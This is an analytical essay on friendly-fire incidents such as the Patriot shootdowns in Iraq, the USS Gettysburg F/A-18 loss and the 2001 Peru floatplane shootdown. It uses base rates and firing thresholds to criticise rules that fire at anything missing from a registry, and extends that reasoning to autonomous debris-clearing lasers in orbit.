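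Investigators found that two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. According to Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings. The published summary did not explain the misidentification, so it is unclear whether White's IFF had failed too. It is also unclear how much weight to give the two batteries' agreement, because if they used the same software and broad criteria, one could easily repeat the other's mistake.

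Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that they also targeted a third coalition aircraft.

### Friendly data that does not reach the operators

In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18 fighter jets, even though its strike group had data that could have identified the jet. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group, which was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group had just carried out its first strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and then spent several hours defending itself against their cruise missiles and drones, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*.

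In the early hours of 22 December, Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier. The first jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected shortly before it hit. The second crew switched on their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Air Force Times reported that Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

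The ship had two main ways of recognising friendly aircraft, and both had been unreliable for weeks. One was Link 16, a radio network on which aircraft and ships share their positions and identities. It went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shots. The other was IFF. According to the Navy investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF displays sometimes went stale or failed to show replies in the encrypted Mode 5. Sometimes the system did not connect IFF data with tracks from the network that combines the group's radars. A jet could therefore answer correctly and still appear on Gettysburg's screens as if it had not answered.

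The people on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, because nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. A missing IFF reply is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile when the system works, and no evidence when it is broken. The watch team could not tell from the screen whether a reply was missing because the system had failed. They had labelled the first two F/A-18s "unknown" rather than "friendly", and then misidentified the first as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

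This was worse because observers on Gettysburg wrongly believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. If they had, any remaining track could not have been friendly. This is the closed-world assumption applied to an outdated list, and it made a missing friendly label look like proof that the track was not friendly.

The last automatic check may have had the same weakness. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial blog post by Station HYPO, Gettysburg's missile system sends a Mode 5 query before every shot and refuses to fire if it receives a positive reply. If that reply is lost, the check does not block the shot, just as it would not for an enemy.

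Other sensors were little help. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. The crew also had limited experience of the group's flying routine, because Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days earlier. They took no part in planning the day's strikes, and the air wing's air defence briefing did not reach all the units involved. When the Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, the group switched some strike jets to defending the ships, a change that surprised Gettysburg's captain.

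While the first missile was in the air, the strike group's military lawyer noticed blue tracks, the marking for friendly aircraft, on what others had identified as a missile. A voice on the radio then called, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the battle watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose reported that investigators concluded people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

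The investigation still held the captain responsible. It found that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent", although action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises people rather than equipment. It cites too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake) on the cruiser.

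But the Navy also found that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was not limited to Gettysburg. Officials told reporters in December 2025 that since the shootdown the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting problems in the Aegis combat system and had started 15 training initiatives. If the same fault existed across the fleet, it would have been risky to treat the shootdown as one captain's error.

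### A record that nobody checks in time

On 20 April 2001, a Peruvian fighter shot down a small floatplane carrying American missionaries, ten minutes after the fighter's crew had read the floatplane's registration number. The attack killed Veronica Bowers and her infant daughter Charity and wounded the pilot, Kevin Donaldson. Bowers' husband and son survived.

The fighter was part of a joint programme to stop drug flights between Peru and Colombia. A CIA tracker aircraft found suspicious planes and guided Peruvian fighters to them. A Peruvian officer on the tracker passed messages between the fighter and the commanders on the ground. Under the agreed procedure, the fighter would first radio the plane and signal to it, then fire warning shots, and only then shoot to disable it.

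The crews first had two records to check. According to the CIA Inspector General's *Procedures Used in Narcotics Airbridge Denial Program in Peru, 1995-2001* (2008), the tracker's crew were supposed to read the number on the plane's tail and have the ground commander compare it with a list of registered aircraft. The Peruvian officer on board was also supposed to carry a copy. If the crew couldn't read the number, they were to send a description of the plane to the command post, which would check it against flight plans. A match in either record would end the interception.

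At night, the programme came close to the pure registry rule. Peru banned civil aircraft from the zone after dark, except for scheduled airliners and planes with specific permission, and treated all others as illegal. But the missionaries were flying in daylight, when a missing flight plan was much weaker evidence that a flight was illegal. Civil pilots did not consistently file plans for flights over the remote jungle, and the Peruvian Air Force could not efficiently check the plans they did file.

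Donaldson had told the Iquitos control tower by telephone about a round trip and filed a flight plan by radio for the outward flight. He closed that plan when he arrived. On the morning of the return flight, he took off at about 9:39 without contacting air traffic control, so no plan was active. The command post searched for one, correctly found none and classified the plane as a suspect, although the missing plan meant only that the pilot had not yet called in.

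People at a nearby air base came close to preventing the mistake. They knew the floatplane had spent the night in the border area and wanted to make sure nobody mistook it for a target, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Peru Investigation Report* (2001). At about 10:00 they asked the Iquitos tower about the plane by number. The tower replied that the plane was still at Islandia, the town where it had landed the day before, but it had left about 20 minutes earlier. The base did not tell the command post about the exchange, because the plane had no active flight plan.

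The tracker's crew had stayed too far back to read the plane's number because they feared its pilot would see them and escape across the border. The fighter's crew got close enough to read it. The times below come from the Inspector General's report.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 10:35 | The fighter's crew see the floatplane |
| 10:36–10:37 | The Peruvian officer on the tracker calls it on three radio frequencies |
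| 10:38 | The fighter's crew read the number, OB-1408 |
| 10:40 | The Peruvian officer asks for permission to shoot |
| 10:41 | The command post approves |
| 10:45 | He passes on the number with a second request, and the command post approves again |
| 10:46 | Donaldson tells the Iquitos tower that the military has appeared; 11 seconds later the fighter reports firing |
| 10:48 | A second firing pass hits the floatplane |

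The command post first approved the shooting before it had the aircraft's registration number. The second approval came three seconds after the Peruvian officer passed the number on, which was too little time to look it up. According to the State Department, several witnesses said that nobody at the command post heard the number. Nobody compared it with the aircraft register, where a Peruvian civil aircraft should have appeared.

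Donaldson did not hear the radio calls because he was using his other radio. One of the three frequencies had reportedly been out of service for about four years. The State Department describes at least two bursts of warning shots, fired from behind at an angle that made them hard to see, but the Inspector General found no sign that the fighter had fired any. The Inspector General's account probably deserves more weight because it is later and draws on videotapes and more than 200 interviews.

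There was also evidence that the plane was harmless. It was heading into Peru rather than towards the border, and the tracker's American pilot remarked that it was flying too high for a smuggler and, later, that it was not trying to escape. But he spoke in English, and the Peruvian officer beside him did not understand several of these remarks. The fighter's crew meanwhile mistook the plane's turns along the river for evasion. The missing flight plan was not the only reason for the shooting, but it had first made the plane a suspect, and later observations mostly reached the commander in a form that fitted that suspicion.

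The Inspector General found that crews had also failed to identify the target properly in eight of the programme's 14 earlier shootdowns. In five of those they never got a tail number, and in two more the commander approved the shooting before they had one. Participants said the full procedure took time and might have let the target escape, and that shooting a plane down was easier than forcing it to land. CIA officers knew about most of the violations but kept reporting that the programme followed its rules.

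In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes also had a usable record, an airline timetable, but misread it before shooting down an airliner.

### What a better list would fix

A more complete list would clearly have helped in only one of these cases, the loss of CBP's drone. The table leaves out White's F/A-18 because the published findings do not explain why the batteries misidentified it.

| Target | Would a fuller list have helped? | What else might have prevented the shot |
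| --- | --- | --- |
| Balloon near El Paso | No | A closer look at the object |
| CBP drone | Yes, if the laser crew could see it | A call to CBP before firing |
| RAF Tornado | Partly | A cockpit warning, or narrower missile criteria |
| F/A-18s near Gettysburg | No | An alert that IFF was not working |
| Missionary floatplane | No | Holding fire until someone had looked up the number |

A list of serial numbers would not have been enough to identify even CBP's drone, because a laser crew sees a small object at a certain place and height. The list would also have to show where each agency's drones are at that moment. Anyone who broke into such a list could follow every border patrol drone, so agencies may prefer to share only when and where they plan to fly. A laser crew would then still know that the drone overhead might be friendly.

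The Tornado is a partial case because its flight followed published procedures for speed and height. A battery with those procedures and a good picture of the airspace might have recognised it without a transponder reply. The battery needed a second way to match the aircraft to information the coalition already had.

In the Gettysburg and floatplane cases, how a system handles a failed lookup matters more than the length of the list. A search can find a match, find no match, or give no valid answer because a link is down or nobody has run it yet. A system with a simple registry rule fires in both of the last two cases. Software could separate them by recording when each source last worked and disregarding the lack of a match from that source after that time. In Peru, the equivalent would have been a rule that the commander could not approve the shooting until someone had reported the result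 of the tail number check.

A better list can prevent only some of the errors that leave a friendly aircraft unidentified. As a rough illustration, suppose that a friendly aircraft is safe only if someone enters it in the registry, the entry reaches the agency with the weapon, the transponder replies, the ship or battery displays the reply, and the operators check it in time. If each step works 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five work is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so nearly one friendly aircraft in ten would not be identified in time. A perfect shared list would eliminate errors in the first two steps and raise the chance to 0.98³, or about 94%, but about one aircraft in 17 would still not be identified in time.

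Real faults are not independent. The Patriot battery's missing communications equipment limited its view of the airspace and may also have kept it from getting the Mode 1 codes. When faults cluster like this, fewer aircraft are affected by any fault, but a backup check is more likely to fail along with the check it backs up.

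## How often would the rule hit something harmless?

How often the rule would hit something harmless depends on how many harmless objects the registry misses and how many real threats there are. When real threats make up a very small share of all detected objects (a low *base rate*), as they do almost everywhere in peacetime, most unlisted objects will be harmless even if the registry is nearly complete.

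### An invented example

Suppose a defence system tracks 1,000 objects, of which 5 are hostile and 995 are harmless (these figures are invented). The registry lists none of the hostile objects and omits 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10. Under the registry rule, the system fires at all of the roughly 15 unlisted objects, of which only 5, or 33%, are hostile.

This registry covers 99% of harmless traffic, but two out of three objects the system fires at are harmless. There are so many harmless objects that the unregistered 1% outnumber the attackers two to one.

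In general, if *b* is the base rate of hostile objects and *u* is the share of harmless objects that the registry misses, the share of unlisted objects that are hostile is *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*u*). The table keeps the number of attackers at 5 and varies *u*.

| Harmless objects missing from the registry | Harmless targets | Hostile targets | Hostile share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 83% |
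| 0.5% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 5% |

The rule hits more enemies than harmless objects only if the attackers in the sky outnumber the harmless objects missing from the registry. This is hard to achieve because five identification steps that each work 98% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, leave nearly 10% of friendly aircraft unidentified, which is close to the bottom row. On a day without an attack, every unlisted object is harmless, however good the registry is.

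In this example, a hostile object is 100 times as likely as a harmless one to be missing from the registry, so a missing entry is strong evidence of hostility. It raises the odds from one hostile object for every 199 harmless ones to about one for every two. Most of the objects the rule fires at are still harmless because hostile objects are so rare to begin with.

### Adding a test of behaviour

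The system could also check how each unlisted object behaves, for example whether it flies straight at the defended site and ignores radio calls. Suppose that, in the same invented example, this check flags 95% of threats and 5% of harmless unlisted objects. On average, it would flag 4.75 of the 5 attackers and 0.5 of the 10 harmless objects, raising the hostile share of the targets from 33% to about 90%.

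The drawback is that the system now lets one attacker in 20 through. The improvement also depends on the 5% figure being right for *unlisted* objects, which can differ a lot from ordinary traffic. Whatever causes an aircraft to be unlisted may also make it fly strangely. For example, a damaged aircraft might lose its transponder and radio, leave its planned route and head straight for the nearest runway, which could be the one the system is defending.

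If half of the harmless unlisted objects behave oddly, the test flags about 5 of them along with the 4.75 attackers, and the share of flagged objects that are hostile falls to about 49%. Engineers who measured the test's error rate on healthy aircraft would still expect 91%.

### Base rates in two wars

Enemy objects made up a much smaller share of the total in Iraq in 2003 than in the invented example. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance there. It counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, against nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. The board gave the ratio of friendly to enemy objects as 4,000 to 1, though its own figures work out to about 4,600 to 1.

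If the registry had missed 1% of those flights, a pure registry rule would have produced about 410 friendly targets and 9 hostile ones, making about 98% of the targets friendly. To reduce the friendly share to half, the registry could have missed no more than one flight in 4,600. The board found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, so a registry that relied on it would probably have missed far more.

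Patriot, which did not rely on IFF alone, did much better than the registry rule would have. It shot down nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of its 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. Those two accidents amount to about one per 20,000 coalition flights. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny error rate per flight can mean that a large share of the targets hit are friendly.

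The board also pointed out that there were many chances for a mistake. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units, so if each had seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings. At one error per million sightings, the units would have misidentified two or three aircraft.

The 2026 war with Iran began with a very different base rate. By the fourth day, Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* by the Washington think tank CSIS. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 11,000 US combat flights in the first 29 days. At that average rate, US forces would have flown about 1,500 times in the first four days, fewer than the number of drones and missiles Iran launched. If 1% of those flights were unlisted, over 99% of all unlisted objects would have been hostile.

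This comparison is very rough. It leaves out Israeli, Gulf and civilian aircraft, and Iran's launches were spread over several countries. It probably also understates how much the US flew in the first days. But the base rate was clearly orders of magnitude higher than in 2003.

The number of harmless objects the rule hits depends on how many fly past and how many of those the registry misses. More attackers would raise the share of targets that are hostile, but the rule would still hit just as many harmless ones. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in the first three days of the war, but all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

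### Three objects over North America

The number of unlisted objects also depends on what the radar is set to detect. On 4 February 2023 the US military shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. Between 10 and 12 February, US fighters shot down three more objects, over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron, without knowing what they were.

At a Department of Defense (2023) briefing on 12 February, General Glen VanHerck, who commanded North American air defence, said the military was suddenly finding such things because his command had adjusted some of its radars' "velocity gates", which filter out slow objects as clutter. The radars could now pick up small objects, including those drifting at about the speed of the wind. An official quoted by CNN (2023) the next day said that anyone who sets a radar to look for a certain thing is more likely to find it. In the White House's *Remarks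 by President Biden on the United States Response* (2023), the president said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky.

In the invented example, suppose a wider filter adds 20 drifting balloons, all harmless and unlisted. The number of tracks rises by only 2%, but unlisted objects increase from 15 to 35, and the share of them that are hostile falls from 33% to 14%. A more sensitive radar can therefore make the registry rule worse unless somebody extends the registry to match.

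Four days after the last shot, the intelligence agencies assessed that all three objects were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or researchers. If so, every object the fighters shot down without identifying it was harmless in intent. Three is a small sample, but the result is about what one would expect after widening a filter over a continent at peace. The Chinese balloon doesn't count in the rule's favour, because the agencies had already established its origin.

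These decisions rested on more than a missing record. VanHerck could fire without further permission only at an object that showed a hostile act or intent, and none of these did. He judged that the Lake Huron object was not a military threat, but it was unknown, wasn't communicating with anyone, and had appeared without notice, so the decision went to the president. Officials cited the risk of a collision with an airliner and possible surveillance near sensitive sites. A research balloon at an airliner's altitude can be dangerous even if its owner means no harm, which makes the shots easier to defend than the registry rule would be.

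Biden promised "a better inventory" of unmanned objects above the United States and sharper rules for telling dangerous objects from the rest. In the example, an inventory that covered 18 of the 20 new balloons would bring the hostile share back up to about 29%, but the original 10 harmless objects would still be missing from it.

### The firing threshold

Whether a 33% chance that an object is hostile justifies firing depends on how bad it would be to hit a harmless object compared with letting a hostile one through.

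Let *p* be the probability that the object is a threat. *Cf* is the loss from hitting something harmless, and *Cm* is the loss that firing at a real threat prevents. If the crew fires, the expected loss from a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *Cf*. If it holds fire, the expected loss is *p* × *Cm*. Firing does less harm when

(1 − *p*) × *Cf* < *p* × *Cm*.

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *Cf* / (*Cf* + *Cm*).

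Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces this use to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* explains that they asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the examples of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly, and cancer, which a doctor will want to be nearly certain of before starting chemotherapy.

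*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a paper on software that detects an irregular heartbeat, derives a version of the formula above with four losses, one for each combination of decision and true condition. It reduces to the formula above if *Cf* is the extra loss from acting when there is no disease and *Cm* is the extra loss from failing to act when there is.

For air defence, suppose that shooting down a real attacker saves 30 lives. This number, *Cm*, must include only the lives saved by the shot itself. If an attack would kill 60 people but another layer of defence would stop half of such attackers anyway, *Cm* is 30.

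| People aboard if the object is harmless | Threshold for firing | Is 33% enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (a balloon) | 0% | Yes |
| 2 (a two-seat jet) | 6% | Yes |
| 30 (a small passenger plane) | 50% | No |
| 290 (an airliner) | 91% | No |

The registry rule does not use *p* or the threshold. It fires at an unlisted balloon or airliner whether 83% of unlisted objects are hostile or 5%. Even the behaviour test, which raised the hostile share to 90.5%, would not quite justify firing at a possible airliner, for which the threshold is 90.6%. At that share, the expected losses from firing and holding fire are almost equal.

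The top row helps explain the decisions to fire in February 2023. When nobody is aboard the object or underneath it, the threshold for firing is close to zero, so firing can be reasonable even if the object is almost certainly harmless.

The crew usually doesn't know which row applies, so *Cf* is an average over the harmless things the object might be. Suppose that of the 10 harmless unlisted objects in the example, 8 carry nobody, one is a two-seat jet and one is an airliner with 290 people aboard. The average is 29.2 lives and the threshold is 49%, so a 33% chance of hostility is too low to fire. If the radar then shows that the object is much too small to be an airliner, the average drops to about 0.2 lives and the threshold to under 1%, so the chance of hostility is now high enough to fire, even though the object is still unidentified.

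The formula assumes that the crew must decide now. If there is still time to check, a probability above the threshold does not justify deciding without checking.

### Harm to people on the ground

An interceptor that misses has to come down somewhere, and so does the wreckage of anything it hits. This harm occurs whether or not the target was a real threat. If *D* is the expected loss on the ground from firing, the threshold becomes

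*p* > (*Cf* + *D*) / (*Cf* + *Cm*).

If *D* is greater than *Cm*, the threshold is above 100%. The crew should then hold fire even if they are certain the object is hostile, because the shot would do more harm than the attacker.

On 9 March 2026, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. The US military and Bahrain blamed an Iranian drone. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) used a video of the launch to trace a Patriot interceptor to the neighbourhood. They calculated that it was no more than about 260 metres above sea level when it passed out of view, 1.3 seconds before the flash. The damage was spread over several blocks, with no crater or sign of drone wreckage. They concluded that the interceptor's own explosion had probably caused most of the damage.

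Bahrain then acknowledged that a Patriot was involved. Its spokesperson said the missile had hit an Iranian drone in mid-air and saved lives (Reuters, *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds*, 2026). Neither government has produced evidence of a drone. Lewis and colleagues thought a malfunction was the most plausible explanation, but they also considered a real low-flying drone and a false radar echo.

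Whichever explanation is right, the explosion injured people. If the missile was an older PAC-2, as the damage suggests, its warhead held roughly 50 kg of explosive, about as much as the whole warhead of a Shahed-136, the Iranian drone it may have been aimed at. The researchers judged that even if there was a real drone, such a low shot put civilians at as much risk as the drone did. In the formula's terms, *D* was about as large as *Cm*, which would make the shot hard to justify at any level of certainty.

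A missile also hit a house in the Polish village of Wyryki-Wola on the night of 9–10 September 2025, when an F-35 fired at Russian drones that had crossed the border. The missile exploded on the roof and damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars, but injured nobody. Prosecutors closed the case a year later and called the damage an "unavoidable collateral consequence" of a rapid response to an immediate threat, according to Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026). Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) reported that it remains classified whether a person or the equipment failed.

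Most of the drones were unarmed decoys, according to PCh24.pl's *Zeszłoroczny atak dronów niewyjaśniony. Prokuratura umorzyła śledztwo* (2026). Shooting down a decoy prevents little harm, since it has no explosive and will crash somewhere anyway. The pilots presumably could not tell which drones were armed, so the right *Cm* for their decision was an average over armed and unarmed drones. That average would have been much lower than the *Cm* for a raid in which every drone carried a warhead.

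Falling debris can also kill people when an interception succeeds. In September 2026, debris from an intercepted Houthi drone killed one person and injured two in Taif province, Saudi Arabia, according to the Associated Press report *Saudi civil defense says falling debris from intercepted Houthi drone kills 1* (2026). Whether the interception saved more people than it harmed depends on where the drone would have gone.

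*D* is probably easy to underestimate, because officials may blame the attacker for damage done by an interceptor. Reuters' *Polish missile likely hit house during Russian drone incursion, says minister* (2025) recounted that Polish authorities at first said a drone had probably hit the house in Wyryki-Wola. Officials in Bahrain also blamed the attacker at first. An estimate based on the first official reports would have missed both cases.

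Crews can reduce *D* by choosing where to shoot. The US military let the Chinese balloon cross the country and shot it down over the sea, because an object the size of several school buses would have endangered people below if it fell on land. Over Lake Huron, the pilots looked for boats and aircraft before they fired. A system that fires as soon as it finds no match cannot take such precautions unless its designers add a separate check of what is below the target.

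### Whether lives can go into a formula

There are good reasons to object to weighing lives against each other by number, as this calculation does. On many moral views, it is worse for a crew to shoot down an airliner and kill its passengers than to hold fire and fail to stop somebody else from killing the same number of people. The passengers have also done nothing to make themselves targets.

The usual reply is that any firing rule implicitly weighs these losses against the harm of letting an attacker through. Firing when only 33% of unlisted objects are hostile makes sense only if hitting a harmless object is at most half as bad as letting an attacker through. With the Iraqi ratio and 1% of flights unlisted, hitting a friendly aircraft would have to be at most about 2% as bad as letting a missile through, and few commanders would agree to that figure if they saw it.

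Software makes it easy to overlook the relative harm of false positives and false negatives. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a program for examining machine-learning models in which users can set this ratio. The default is 1, which treats the two errors as equally bad. For a weapon, that would mean firing at anything more than 50% likely to be hostile, even if it might be an airliner.

The formula can also account for part of the objection. Someone who thinks killing a bystander is ten times as bad as failing to save one can multiply *Cf* by ten. The threshold for the two-seat jet then rises from 6% to 40%, so a 33% chance of hostility is no longer enough to justify firing. The threshold for the airliner rises to 99%. Someone who would never fire at a possible airliner in effect sets the threshold at 100%.

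But the reply doesn't settle every version of the objection. A commander who refuses to fire at a possible airliner may be obeying a prohibition, and it's a stretch to say the commander put a number on the harm just because some number would lead to the same decision. The reply works better against the registry rule, which has no such prohibition and fires at the airliner.

People compare lives in this way when they judge a weapon after its use. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told SpaceNews that Patriot had caused several deaths in Iraq but had likely saved hundreds of lives. Even if he is right, his estimate only compares having Patriot with not having it. A commander choosing a firing rule needs to know how many of those lives a more cautious rule would also have saved, and whether that rule would have spared the three airmen whom Patriot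 killed.

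## What would a debris-clearing laser do with objects missing from the satellite catalogue?

A laser built to clear small debris from orbit would have to fire at objects missing from the satellite catalogue, because almost all small debris is missing from it. Nearly all unlisted objects in orbit are junk, whereas most unlisted objects in peacetime air defence are harmless aircraft, so a rule of firing at anything unlisted would pick the wrong target far less often in orbit. A few unlisted objects could still be working satellites, and one could conceivably be an astronaut.

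Nobody has yet cleared debris with a laser, but engineers have published designs since the late 1980s. In several of them, the laser would find its own targets.

### How a laser pushes debris

The laser sends short, intense pulses that vaporise only a thin layer of a fragment's surface, a process called *ablation*. The vapour shoots away, and the recoil pushes the fragment in the opposite direction. A push against the direction of travel slows the fragment and lowers the lowest point of its orbit. Once that point is low enough, air resistance brings the fragment down and it burns up.

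Phipps, Baker and colleagues (2011), in *Removing Orbital Debris With Lasers*, worked out what a laser on the ground would need. They calculate the change in speed from one pulse as

Δ*v* = *ηCΦ* / *μ*.

*Φ* is the pulse's energy per square metre at the target, *C* is the push that each joule produces, and *μ* is the fragment's mass per square metre of cross-section. The factor *η* allows for tumbling and awkward shapes. With the paper's values (*Φ* = 53,000 J/m², *C* = 75 millionths of a newton-second per joule, *μ* = 10 kg/m² and *η* = 0.3), one pulse slows the fragment by about 12 cm/s. To bring it down, the laser must slow it by up to 150 m/s, which takes up to about 1,250 pulses. At 12.5 pulses a second, that takes up to 100 seconds, which fits within a single pass overhead. The laser would need a mirror 13 metres wide to focus the beam to a 31 cm spot 1,000 km away.

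Light also pushes on objects without vaporising them, but Phipps and colleagues estimate that this push is 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker than the push from vaporising material. Mason, Stupl and colleagues (2011) proposed using it in a 5 kW ground laser that would nudge a piece of debris over several passes, enough to keep it from hitting another piece. Such a weak beam would do less damage to a satellite hit by mistake, but it could not clear the debris away.

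The same formula suggests that 1,250 pulses from an ablating laser would slow a 1 kg satellite 10 cm on each side (*μ* of about 100 kg/m²) by roughly 15 m/s and lower the bottom of its orbit by some 50 km. For a one-tonne satellite, Phipps and colleagues estimate that the laser would change its speed by at most 35 cm/s per pass. But the pulses hitting its cameras and solar cells would be strong enough to vaporise aluminium, so a mistake could ruin the satellite and leave it in orbit as new debris.

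### Designs that find their own targets

Phipps and colleagues wanted to remove both large derelicts, which are in the catalogue, and small fragments, most of which are not. They suggested finding the fragments by illuminating them with the same laser that would push them. Pieters and Noomen think a ground station could not do this, because objects under 10 cm are too small to track from Earth. They favour a laser in orbit that detects nearby debris and works autonomously. Phipps had also switched to an orbiting laser by 2014, when *L'ADROIT* proposed putting an ultraviolet laser on a satellite.

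*Demonstration designs for the remediation of space debris* (Ebisuzaki, Quinn and colleagues, 2015) gives the most detailed account of how such a laser would pick targets. It proposes starting on the International Space Station with a wide-angle telescope designed to observe cosmic rays. The telescope would detect sunlight reflected by debris, and software would pick out anything that moved in a straight line against the background. A second telescope would then send out laser pulses and time their reflections to find the object's exact position. The laser would then fire at full strength.

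The published sequence does not include a catalogue check. The closest step is a recommendation to probe the object with rapid pulses and start ablation only once its spin is known. This step is meant to help aim the push, but a designer could also use it to check whether the object is debris. The check would have to be quick, because an encounter at a distance of 100 km and a relative speed of 10 km/s lasts about ten seconds. The final version, a free-flying satellite near 800 km altitude, would treat about 100,000 objects a year, or one every five minutes.

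In *Space debris remediation using space-based lasers*, Walker and Vasile (2023) assume no prior knowledge of the fragments' orbits. Each satellite in their constellation has a camera that scans a cone of sky behind it, and when the camera finds a fragment, the laser turns towards it. Walker and Vasile chose an altitude of 1,200 km because debris there stays in orbit for a very long time, so slowing a fragment by only 10 m/s shortens its time in orbit by more than a decade.

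They also point out that the cameras could gradually build a catalogue of the fragments they detect. A more cautious operator could therefore record an object at the first encounter, check with satellite owners, and fire only if the object comes past again. But many fragments might never come back within range, so this approach would remove much less debris.

None of the proposed lasers has yet removed debris. Bulgakova (2025), in *On Space Debris Removal by Lasers*, reports successful laboratory work on the recoil but no real removal experiment in space. In April 2021, the Australian company Electro Optic Systems announced a ground laser for tracking and moving debris, which Handmer (2022) describes as dual-use technology, meaning it has military and civilian uses. A European project that began in 2025 is studying lasers carried by high-altitude balloons, and a Japanese company aims to launch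 a prototype into orbit in 2027.

### How much the catalogue leaves out

On 2 November 2026, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) reported that surveillance networks regularly track and catalogue about 47,360 objects. Using a statistical model, it estimates that 68,450 objects in orbit are larger than 10 cm and another 1.5 million are between 1 and 10 cm. By these estimates, the catalogue covers at most 69% of objects larger than 10 cm and about 3% of all objects larger than 1 cm.

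A laser built to remove debris between 1 and 10 cm can't be limited to catalogued objects, because it would then leave nearly all of that debris in orbit. Phipps and colleagues consider these pieces the most hazardous, since satellites can't dodge untracked debris and shielding works only against smaller pieces.

Many objects in the catalogue aren't worth sparing, either. ESA counts about 15,800 functioning satellites, and the other two thirds of the entries are dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments. The laser would need a current record of which satellites still work, since one can fail overnight. A sensible registry rule would be to spare every working satellite on the list and fire at anything else that looks like debris.

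### Satellites that the list would miss

A laser that fired at any object missing from the catalogue would endanger working satellites that it could not match to a catalogue entry. A rocket may release dozens of satellites at once, and trackers need time to work out which is which. Some governments don't disclose where their military satellites are. A satellite that has just used its thrusters is no longer where the catalogue predicts.

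A small manoeuvre can cause a working, catalogued satellite to be treated as unlisted. In a nearly circular orbit, changing a satellite's speed by Δ*v* along its direction of travel shifts its position along the orbit by about 3Δ*v* × *t* after a time *t*. A change of 10 cm/s therefore puts it about 26 km from its predicted position a day later. If the software accepts a match only within 10 km, it will treat the satellite as unlisted.

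| Object | Why the laser may find no match | What might still protect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newly released satellite | Trackers have not sorted out the launch | Its size, or a notice from the launch company |
| Satellite that has just manoeuvred | The catalogue predicts its old orbit | Its size, or the operator's manoeuvre plan |
| Undisclosed satellite | Its owner keeps it off the public list | Its size |
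| Astronaut outside a station | The catalogue lists the station only | Size, and a no-fire zone around the station |

Undisclosed satellites cause a political problem as well. A government that damaged a rival's secret satellite could say that its laser system had misclassified an unlisted object as debris, and the owner could disprove this only by revealing what the satellite was and where it flew.

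The laser would also make the catalogue less accurate. Fox, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Encounter Geometry Effects on Space-Based Laser Debris Remediation and Estimation*, criticise earlier studies for assuming that engineers know exactly how hard each pulse pushes. The push depends on what the debris is made of, which is seldom known. According to Phipps and colleagues, *C*, the push per unit of laser energy, can vary from 50 to 320 millionths for aluminium alone, depending on the condition of its surface.

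Suppose the laser fires ten pulses meant to slow a fragment by 1.2 m/s and then loses track of it. Over that range of *C*, the actual change in speed could be from 0.8 to 5.1 m/s, so a day later the fragment could be between about 200 and 1,300 km from where it would otherwise have been. Operators of nearby satellites would not know whether to move them out of its way.

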